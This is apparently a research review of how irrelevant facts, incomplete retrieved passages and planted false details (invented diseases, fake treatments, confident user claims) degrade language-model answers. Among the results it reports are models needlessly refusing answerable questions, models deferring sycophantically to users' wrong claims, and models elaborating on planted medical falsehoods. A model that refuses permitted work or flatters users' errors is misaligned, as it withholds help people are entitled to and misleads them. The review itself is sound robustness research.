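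These are the largest effects in the 2026 studies, and the design helps explain why. The annotators rewrote any hint that was not misleading enough. The models were told to answer with only an option number, so they could not work through the question. They also got about half of the questions wrong without a hint, and the option mentioned in the prompt is a reasonable guess for a model that does not know the answer. GPT-4o seemed the most resistant, but its scores for English questions with hints match its scores for Farsi questions without hints to two decimals, so one pair is probably a copying error.

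Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, tested newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 families. They put a true remark on the same topic into the conversation one turn before the question. Before a problem about making change with coins, for example, the user remarks that the greedy algorithm often fails with certain coin systems. The researchers then calculated a degradation rate:

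degradation rate = questions right without the remark but wrong with it / questions right without the remark

The rate for such remarks was 27.2% on 100 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical questions whose answers another model grades against a rubric. This was higher than the rate for any of the three kinds of social pressure in the same study, such as asking "Are you sure?" The rate includes only losses, some of them due to chance, and Kondrup and colleagues give no rate for asking the same question again, so it is unclear how much of the 27.2% the remarks caused. One of their two mathematics sets has only 15 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by almost seven points.

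*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, August 2026) reports a stronger test. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage that looks relevant but is not needed. The median length was 226 words for the problems and 37 for the added passages. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, producing about 45,000 graded responses. The added passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which is well within chance. The largest loss was 27.3 points.

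Reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the others. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy with and without the passage but did not narrow the gap. Adding the passage lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6% without that request, and from 62.2% to 49.1% with it. On average, the models also rated problems as easier when the passage was included. Akimitsu did not compare the passages with neutral text of the same length, so some of the loss could come from extra text of any kind.

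### Has the effect shrunk?

Long reasoning has made models less vulnerable to unneeded facts in simple problems. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost half as many points as GPT-4o, a model from the same period that doesn't use long reasoning. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) tested 13 models on GSM8K problems with several kinds of added text, and o1-preview was the only one whose performance hardly dropped, according to The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures*. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several fairly small open models, including gpt-oss:20b, still solved every four-step deduction when the prompt contained 128 irrelevant rules. But deepseek-r1:14b, also a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules.

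Akimitsu's results show that plausible additions to hard problems still had a large effect in mid-2026. Those 12 points cannot be compared with the 15 that o1-preview lost in 2024, because the problems and the additions are so different. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 3% and 8% on average when researchers transformed the text of mathematics problems, but those transformations changed the form of a problem without adding facts, so the results don't show how well the models handle unneeded facts. Nobody appears to have published a test of unneeded facts on models released in the second half of 2026, so the size of the effect on those models is unknown.

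### Which features of the added fact matter

Shi and colleagues built their sentences from templates, which let them vary three features independently. The table shows accuracy with step-by-step prompting for two OpenAI models of the time.

| Feature of the added sentence | code-davinci-002: with / without | text-davinci-003: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| On the problem's topic | 63.1% / 80.7% | 63.3% / 72.9% |
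| Mentions someone connected to a character | 68.3% / 76.6% | 68.7% / 68.1% |
| Number of similar size to those in the problem | 70.2% / 74.6% | 67.2% / 69.6% |

The unneeded fact did the most harm in both models when it shared the problem's topic. Sharing a name with the problem, as in "Maria's neighbor", mattered in only one model, and the size of the number in the fact mattered little.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters prompts that contained one target problem among several other complete problems. They varied the number of other problems separately from their similarity to the target. In mathematics, a moderate increase in the number did little harm, but accuracy fell when the other problems shared the target's topic and needed a different operation. Similar distractors did not lower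 accuracy in a task that required following a chain of statements from one named thing to another. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the names in the question, which identify the chain to follow. Similarity therefore seems to matter when it is unclear which information belongs to the question.

The effect of including a usable number in the fact is harder to judge. Most of the GSM-IC sentences contain a number, so the experiment compares numbers of different sizes rather than sentences with and without a number. In CatAttack, the two sentences with a number did at least as much harm in both models as the one about cats, which has no number, but the three sentences differ in many other ways. The kiwi problem suggests that the important factor is whether the number describes the quantity the model is adding up, but no study here varies that factor alone.

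The length of the unneeded text matters when it is extreme. The Decoder reports that in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, irrelevant documents that filled up to 90% of the models' input limit cut the number of solved problems by 56%, while a little unneeded context on the right topic cut it by 7%. The off-topic additions were far longer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of topic and need not contradict the finding that on-topic additions are worse. Harm also does not grow evenly with the amount of distracting text. In the long prompts of *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), much of the total loss came with the first 10% of hard distractor passages.

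GSM-IC puts the unneeded sentence just before the question, CatAttack puts it at the very end, and StabilityBench puts it in an earlier turn. None of these experiments moves the same sentence to different positions, so they don't isolate the effect of position. Kukreja and colleagues found that position made little difference for unrelated text around a one-line factual question, but that may not hold for a problem with several steps.

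### Do models take every fact to be needed?

People who write exercises usually include only what the solver needs. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on such problems and so learned to turn every statement into an operation. This habit would work on ordinary exercises and fail only when someone adds an unneeded fact.

Several results fit this explanation. GPT-4o handled an extra clause easily when the problem needed it and badly when it did not. On-topic sentences, which look most like part of the problem, do the most harm. R1's working on one geometry problem shows the habit directly. The answer was 61, but the question about 175 had been added at the end. R1 ran into contradictions, wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175", and answered 175. Training can also weaken the habit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning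 Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that models trained on problems with strong distractors did better, including on problems unlike those in training.

Telling the model that some facts may be irrelevant removes only part of the harm, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Shi and colleagues added the line "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The accuracy of code-davinci-002 with step-by-step working rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant sentences. The line also recovered about a quarter in text-davinci-003. The improvement came from the permission to ignore information, since the accompanying sentence "Solve grade school math problems" made no significant difference by itself. Adding the permission did not clearly reduce accuracy on ordinary problems.

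Showing models solved problems that contained irrelevant facts had mixed results. The prompts in GSM-IC included one solved problem, and accuracy rose to 76.8% when that problem contained an irrelevant sentence that its solution ignored. When Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved GSM-NoOp problems, Llama-3-8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Gupta and colleagues told their models to answer only the target question, but similar problems nearby still lowered accuracy.

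An instruction of this kind can fail even if the explanation is right. It tells the model that some facts may be unneeded, but the model still has to identify them, which is hardest for the on-topic facts that cause most errors. The modest gain therefore shows that permission to ignore facts is not enough, but it doesn't rule out the habit as a contributing cause. The test also dates from 2023, and there seems to be no equivalent for the models of 2026.

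Other findings count more directly against the explanation. In the soap problem, the step-by-step answer of $96 was wrong even though it didn't use the neighbor's 10 months. Models' answers also changed when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions, and nobody could mistake those for a premise. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of problems, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. The models could evidently leave out the unneeded sentence and often did, so the habit is at most a tendency that varies from one attempt to the next.

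The *TruthTrap* results are open to either reading. When Shafiei and colleagues asked the models to judge the English hints separately, the models rated 45% of them true, 12% false and 42% uncertain. Adding a hint changed the model's answer in 50% of the cases where it rated the hint uncertain, compared with 38% where it rated the hint true. The prompt introduced each hint with "Here is a piece of information", so the models may have treated it as meant to help. But a model is probably least certain about hints on subjects it knows little about, where its own answer is not firm. As *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out about the arithmetic tests, studies of this kind do not show where in the model's computation the failure occurs.

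## Retrieved passages that do not contain the answer

The reasoning problems above gave the model every fact it needed, plus one it didn't need. But a search program often returns passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer. The model should then answer from memory if it can and abstain otherwise. It can fail by inventing an answer or by refusing a question it could have answered.

### When a context is sufficient

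Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a test of whether the supplied text can settle a question. For a question Q and a context C, meaning the passages in the prompt:

(Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q, given what C contains.

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. The definition does not mention the true answer, so a system can apply it even when nobody knows that answer. For the same reason, false text can be sufficient. "The capital of Germany is Munich" is sufficient context for a question about Germany's capital, while a sentence about Paris or computers is not.

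A reader may combine facts from the context but may not supply a missing link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born, but adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York would be enough. If the question is ambiguous, the context has to separate the possible meanings and answer each one. For "What sport does Mia play?", it is enough that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. If the context is ambiguous, it has to include something that resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish the country, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille would establish it. This standard is strict, since a model that guessed France from the first sentence alone would usually be right.

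Joren and colleagues labeled thousands of cases by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. On 115 question-and-context pairs that people had labeled, Gemini was right 93% of the time. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the context was right 81% of the time, and that method requires knowing the answer.

They then tested models on three datasets. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, with web pages people chose to support the answers. MuSiQue has questions that chain together two to four facts, with 20 snippets each. For HotpotQA, a search program retrieved five passages per question. The rater judged the context sufficient for 77% of FreshQA questions but about 45% in the other two sets. A language model compared each response with the reference answer and scored it as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. A hallucination here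 is any answer that does not match the reference, whatever the passages contain.

### Fewer abstentions and more correct answers

Adding passages made the models abstain less. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues do not name the dataset for these figures. A caption elsewhere in the paper links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, but the figures for the other two models do not fit that dataset. According to the paper's table of correct answers, Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA questions correctly with passages, so it cannot also have abstained on 52%. GPT-4o's correct answers and abstentions would likewise total about 110%. For these two models, only the direction of the change is safe to rely on.

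A fall in abstention is not necessarily a fault. On FreshQA, Gemini correctly answered nearly all the questions it stopped abstaining on. It abstained on 18.6% of all questions, was right on about 78%, and was wrong on only about 3%. A model that answered exactly when the context was sufficient would have a similar abstention rate of 23%.

For a smaller model, Mistral 7B, the paper gives all three outcomes with and without passages.

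| Dataset | Passages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

The passages reduced the share of wrong answers in both datasets, although abstentions on MuSiQue fell by 18 points. These are net changes, so some abstentions may still have turned into wrong answers.

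Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude and GPT-4o all answered wrongly more often when the context was insufficient, as it was in 52 of the 115 labeled pairs. Gemini answered 40.4% of those 52 wrongly, compared with 14.3% of the pairs with sufficient context. The rates were 36.5% and 3.2% for Claude, and 15.4% and 12.7% for GPT-4o. There are no results for these questions without passages, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers were caused by the context and how many came from errors the models had already learned.

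Across the three main datasets, the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. They had learned many of the answers in training, and some questions offered only two choices. In other cases the passages supplied one missing fact. For example, one question is about the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages mention the video game and the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer the connection. On the 52 hand-labeled questions, which were harder to guess, the same models answered only 10% to 23% correctly.

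### Does any added text raise confidence?

Joren and colleagues suggested that any contextual information may make a model more confident and so less likely to abstain, but they did not test this. Later experiments support a narrower version of the hypothesis.

The most direct support comes from *Reasoning Shift* (2026), in which models rated their confidence in a partly finished solution. On average, they rated the same reasoning higher when the prompt contained extra context. But this experiment tested reasoning in progress, not answers based on retrieved passages.

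Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, found that plainly off-topic text has the opposite effect to the one the hypothesis predicts. They gave models one document at a time and classed questions as "easy" if the model could answer them unaided and "hard" if it could not. The table shows how often Google's Gemma3-27B abstained on trivia questions.

| Document | Base model, easy | Instruction-tuned, easy | Base model, hard | Instruction-tuned, hard |
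|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.4% | 3.1% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| On topic, no answer | 4.7% | 61.8% | 12.8% | 74.2% |
| From another question | 3.8% | 97.6% | 19.0% | 98.1% |

With an unrelated document, the tuned model refused almost every question, including those it could answer unaided. It made more mistakes when the document was on topic but lacked the answer. On hard questions, it answered wrongly 25.1% of the time with such a document, compared with 1.9% with an unrelated one. Other models refused less often. With an unrelated document, Llama 4 still answered 39% of its easy trivia questions correctly, compared with 1.7% for Gemma.

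In a small experiment in *I Don't Know* (2026), a GPT-based system answered 22 of 30 questions confidently when it had relevant passages and 19 when the passages were incomplete. But when the passages were irrelevant, four versions of the system expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 runs.

Refusal and overconfidence can also increase together. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by how well 16 sampled answers agreed. When all ten passages were irrelevant, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 36.3%, and it refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer. When models of this size did answer, they were strongly overconfident. Replacing one of the ten passages with a useful one reduced Qwen's refusals to zero. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones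 lowered both accuracy and certainty on two of three datasets, which is also evidence against a general rise in confidence.

These results suggest that a model is most likely to answer wrongly when a passage looks as if it should contain the answer. Obviously irrelevant text more often makes a tuned model refuse. Other turns in the conversation also affect whether a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, an assistant turn that confidently stated an answer lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on an answer raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41.3 points, perhaps because the model could not confirm the claim.

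Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to see how they choose between answering and abstaining. They compared the logits of possible first tokens:

margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that the leading answer token is more likely than the leading abstention token. In one example with an unanswerable question, the margin was 3.25, so the answer token was about 26 times as likely. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

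The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that an answer was missing, but it was still positive for 27% of these questions on average. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a median of about 5% of the models' attention heads and feed-forward networks. Components that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and often did not reverse the decision. The experiment did not compare the same question with and without passages, so it does not show that adding a passage raises the margin.

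### Which passages distract most

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage tempts a model to answer. They told the model to answer from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. For a question q and a passage p that lacks the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.1, the passage scores 0.9. A model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which would raise the score of every passage for that question. Amiraz and colleagues therefore used the measure mainly to rank passages for the same question.

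The highest distraction scores went to passages that lacked the answer but ranked near the top in a good search system. Adding a reranker, a second program that sorts the results again by relevance, made the top passages even more distracting. Better search finds more useful passages, but the useless ones it returns are harder for the model to recognize.

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passage. Those that only discussed a related topic scored lowest for distraction. Passages that mentioned a wrong answer as a possibility, a denied claim or part of a hypothetical scored higher. This suggests that a passage distracts more when it contains something the model can use as an answer, even if the passage doesn't present it as true.

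Falcon-3-3B was asked which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the prompt included a passage with that answer. It also included a distracting passage that described it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the distracting passage discussed other Willie Nelson songs instead, the model answered correctly.

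This kind of harm occurred in all seven models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 to one that contained the answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, while a passage that scored below 0.2 lowered it by only one point. Largely the same passages distracted the different models, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. Passages that assert a false answer are a separate danger. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), 59.6% of the answers that small models gave after such a passage repeated the false name in it.

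### "Don't make it up"

One remedy is to tell the model not to invent anything. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested how this instruction affects a model's use of facts that are present in a long text. They inserted invented facts, which models could not have known from training, into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked 30 questions about each version. The questions tested whether a model could find a stated fact, draw a conclusion from the facts, and avoid inventing an answer when the text had none.

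Both prompts allowed conclusions that followed clearly from the story. The strict prompt also included an instruction to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows each model's scores with the standard and strict prompts, averaged over ten positions of the facts in a text that filled the model's input limit.

| Model | Found stated facts | Drew correct conclusions | Avoided invention |
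|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The instruction made a large difference only to ChatGPT-5-mini, which invented fewer answers but also refused questions whose answers were in the text. At this length, its score for avoiding invention rose 17 points, while its scores on the other tests fell 17 and 20 points. Averaged over all lengths, it gained about 16 points and lost only six and four. A high score for avoiding invention can mislead, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

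Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the full text in nine patterns. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten when most lay near the beginning and end, and none when they clustered around the middle. The researchers attribute such failures to the difficulty of combining dispersed facts, but here the model failed when the facts were closer together, so the facts' position in the middle of the text explains the failure at least as well. Claude's results fit the researchers' account better, since it answered at most 20% of the inference questions correctly when the facts lay near the two ends. Each pattern had only one quiz per prompt, so the result for any single pattern is uncertain.

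### Choosing which answers to give

A system could abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but it would then lose all the correct answers that models give in such cases. Joren and colleagues instead developed a form of selective generation, in which a separate program decides whether to show the model's answer. It uses two signals: the model's own estimate that its answer is correct, and a rater's judgment of whether the context is sufficient. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines them:

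chance that the answer is wrong = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the program learns a, b and c from examples. The system abstains if the estimated chance is above a chosen limit. For open models, the researchers got the confidence figure by sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they were correct. For commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they asked for a probability along with the answer.

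The limit trades coverage (the share of questions the system answers) against accuracy on the questions it answers. On HotpotQA, at about 70% coverage, adding the sufficiency signal improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by over five points compared with using confidence alone. Out of 1,000 questions, that would mean at least 35 more correct answers among the 700 answered, with 300 left unanswered. Gemma 27B gained over ten points on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was rarely right, the signal did not improve its accuracy.

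Zhou and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost answers by first checking whether the model could answer without the passages. Their program compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, then decides whether to use them, ignore them or abstain. In a test with ten irrelevant passages per question, it wrongly refused 28.2% of the questions the model should have answered, compared with 77.0% for a simple confidence threshold. The share of responses that were either correct answers or proper refusals rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. The method takes more computation because the model must answer each question several times both with and without the passages.

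### Training models to abstain

Another approach is to train the model itself to say "I don't know". Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them. They chose the 400 at random in one version, and in another from questions whose passages did not contain enough information to answer them. Both versions abstained less than the untrained model, although the paper's introduction says such training can increase abstention. On MuSiQue, abstention fell from 11.8% to 1.2% and 2.2%, while wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Both versions still abstained more than a model trained only on real answers, which never abstained.

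Training can raise or lower wrongful refusals, depending on the method. Zhou and colleagues compared two methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, again testing with ten irrelevant passages. The first used no passages in training and taught the model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly. This raised wrongful refusals from 35.5% to 67.8%. The second included irrelevant passages in the training prompts and taught the model to answer if it knew the answer. Wrongful refusals fell to 27.0%, and the combined share of correct answers and proper refusals rose from 29.0% to 62.0%. But when one of the ten passages was useful, this model scored 78.7%, below the original model's 86.3%, because it sometimes refused even though the answer was available.

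Amiraz and colleagues trained models to answer correctly despite highly distracting passages. When the passages lacked the answer, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions from Google searches rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Training on ordinary search results raised it only to 21.0%, but led to slightly higher accuracy when the answer was present (62.4% compared with 59.8%).

### Newer models

More recent tests have found both invented answers and unnecessary refusals, with large differences between models. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on passages altered to be incomplete, contradictory or otherwise unusable. It counted a refusal as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. The best scores were 73.0% with one document per question, by Claude Sonnet 4, and 47.4% with several, by DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have refused,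 but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the main questions even though it had enough information.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often 35 open-weight models invent answers. A program generated the documents from a database. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer had to be invented. Others were about details missing from a particular document. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19%, and other leading models had rates of 5% to 7%. With 200,000 tokens, the rate exceeded 10% for every model tested, but only 11 of the 35 could handle that length. GLM 4.5, which had a rate below 2% in the shorter test, was not among them.

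A model could be good at finding facts and still invent answers. The largest Qwen3 general model answered about 90% of all questions correctly in the 32,000-token test, but it invented answers to more than a fifth of the questions whose answer was not in the supplied text. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models released in the second half of 2026, so it is unclear how often those models invent answers or refuse needlessly.

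## False details planted in medical questions

A prompt can contain a false detail, such as a mistyped test name in a patient's notes. In a 2025 study in the journal *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues tested how models respond to such details. Physicians designed 300 patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test. The researchers gave six models the cases, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution.

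Without the caution, the models accepted the invented detail in 66% of cases on average, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). GPT-4o did best, at 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek did worst, at over 80%. The caution lowered the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, made no real difference. This suggests that the false continuations were usually likely outputs, rather than unlikely ones picked by chance.

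### Repeating, elaborating and challenging

One of the invented diseases was "Casper-Lew Syndrome". A model that listed it in a summary of the patient's history would be repeating the false detail. According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025), one model elaborated on the detail, describing a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Those are typical symptoms of meningitis, so a hurried reader might well believe the description. To challenge the detail, the model would have had to reply that it could not identify the disease and ask the doctor to check the name.

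Omar's team counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. The error rates therefore include responses that only repeated the detail, and don't show how often the models made up something new. A response passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out. If the response only left it out, a doctor who had mistyped a test name would not learn of the mistake.

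Besides warning the model, the caution told it to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating, according to the researchers' description quoted by HealthDay. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of these instructions. It also can't show whether the caution makes models doubt real diseases and tests, because every case contained a false detail, so a model that questioned every medical term would have had a perfect score.

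### Later medical tests

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). The model adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions in May and June 2026. Forty-five questions contained an invented item, such as a nonexistent bracket system. Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to these questions and 1.8% of answers to the others. Much of that gap comes from the scoring rules, because the main type of serious error, a made-up treatment protocol, could be recorded only for questions with an invented item. The rate was similar whether the invented item was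 the subject of the question (29.0%) or a detail in an otherwise realistic one (24.8%).

Allaf and Ozcan also searched the answers for phrases that express doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 used at least one in 42.2% of its answers to the 45 questions, and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%. The newest of the five models, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025, so these results do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

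A false detail can also be advice. For a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and another team added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* The study also used health myths from Reddit and short clinical cases. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that, overall, models accepted the false information 32% of the time when prompts kept their original wording.

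### When the model has its own answer

A model has no stored knowledge of Casper-Lew Syndrome that could contradict the prompt. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied cases in which a document contradicts the model's own answer. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the number by factors from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century and replaced names with versions that ranged from slightly different to comical.

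In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. It answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference document gave 30 mg. With that document in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the figure in the document to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

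The table covers the questions where either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

| Model | Only the model was right: kept its answer | Only the model was right: adopted the document's | Only the document was right: adopted the document's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
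| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

The models adopted a false value less often the further it was from their own answer and the more confident they were in that answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens with no document in the prompt. A ten-point rise in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This is weak protection, because even at the steepest rate, a model that is 100% confident would follow the document only about 22 points less often than one that is 50% confident.

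Models also seem more likely to follow false text when it is well written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older experiments. In one, researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In the other, models read a fluent passage supporting the false answer and followed it 96% of the time. The paper also cites a recent finding that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction.

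### Toasters and heroin as treatments

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested much less plausible claims. They started with 203 clinical questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each came with reports of the randomized trials needed to answer it. The researchers then replaced the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as heroin. They left the rest of the text unchanged and let models answer "Uncertain".

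Without the trial reports, the nine models sometimes treated the substitutes as implausible. With the reports, they mostly reached the conclusion that the original trials supported, as if the substitutes were real treatments. A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped only a little. Even with that prompt, no model chose "Uncertain" even 13 percentage points more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. When the reports described a toxic substance, up to 80% of the models' written reasoning showed no sign of detecting a problem.

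Some models elaborated on the false details, as in the Casper-Lew case. One model was given a trial in which the treatment was a SIM card. It invented an explanation that fit the rest of the report, reasoning that the term might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

Mo and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations as it processed altered reports about a "toaster". They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's representations of everyday objects from those of real treatments. After about six mentions in the altered reports, the classifier consistently labeled "toaster" a treatment. This did not happen when the word was scattered among random sentences from other trials, so repetition alone does not explain the change. The result covers only one word in one model.

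In *ClashEval*, models were less likely to accept implausible values, whereas here a bizarre treatment made little difference. Differences in the questions may explain part of the contrast. Wu and colleagues asked about facts in the world, such as a drug's maximum dose, so it was reasonable for a model to answer from memory. Mo and colleagues asked what "these studies" showed, and a faithful answer reports the result even if the study is absurd. They note that a healthcare provider would question this evidence, but they do not argue that models should reject every such text.

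For some tasks, such as turning structured data into prose, a model is right to follow false data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the models' texts scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data were false than when they were true. With a different AI judge, the gap was three to four times as large but still small.

### How confidently the user states the claim

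A user may also state a false claim as an opinion, and the wording affects whether the model corrects it. In the Phare benchmark, phrases such as "I am 100% sure that" made some models up to 15% less able to challenge a false claim, according to The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate*. GPT-4o mini was among the most affected, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much less sensitive. Asking for a short answer also reduced accuracy in many models, largely because a good correction takes more words. In experiments cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), models agreed more with a claim as its wording moved from a question to a statement to a firm conviction.

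Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, compared 21 wordings across 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording, but the difference between confident and hesitant wording was smaller for false claims than for true ones. Accuracy differed by at most two points between users who claimed expertise and users who disclaimed it.

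The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. But the question is arguably a request to repeat the answer "we" just gave, so part of the drop may come from models reasonably reading it that way. The next most harmful wording attributed the answer to an expert in the field and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

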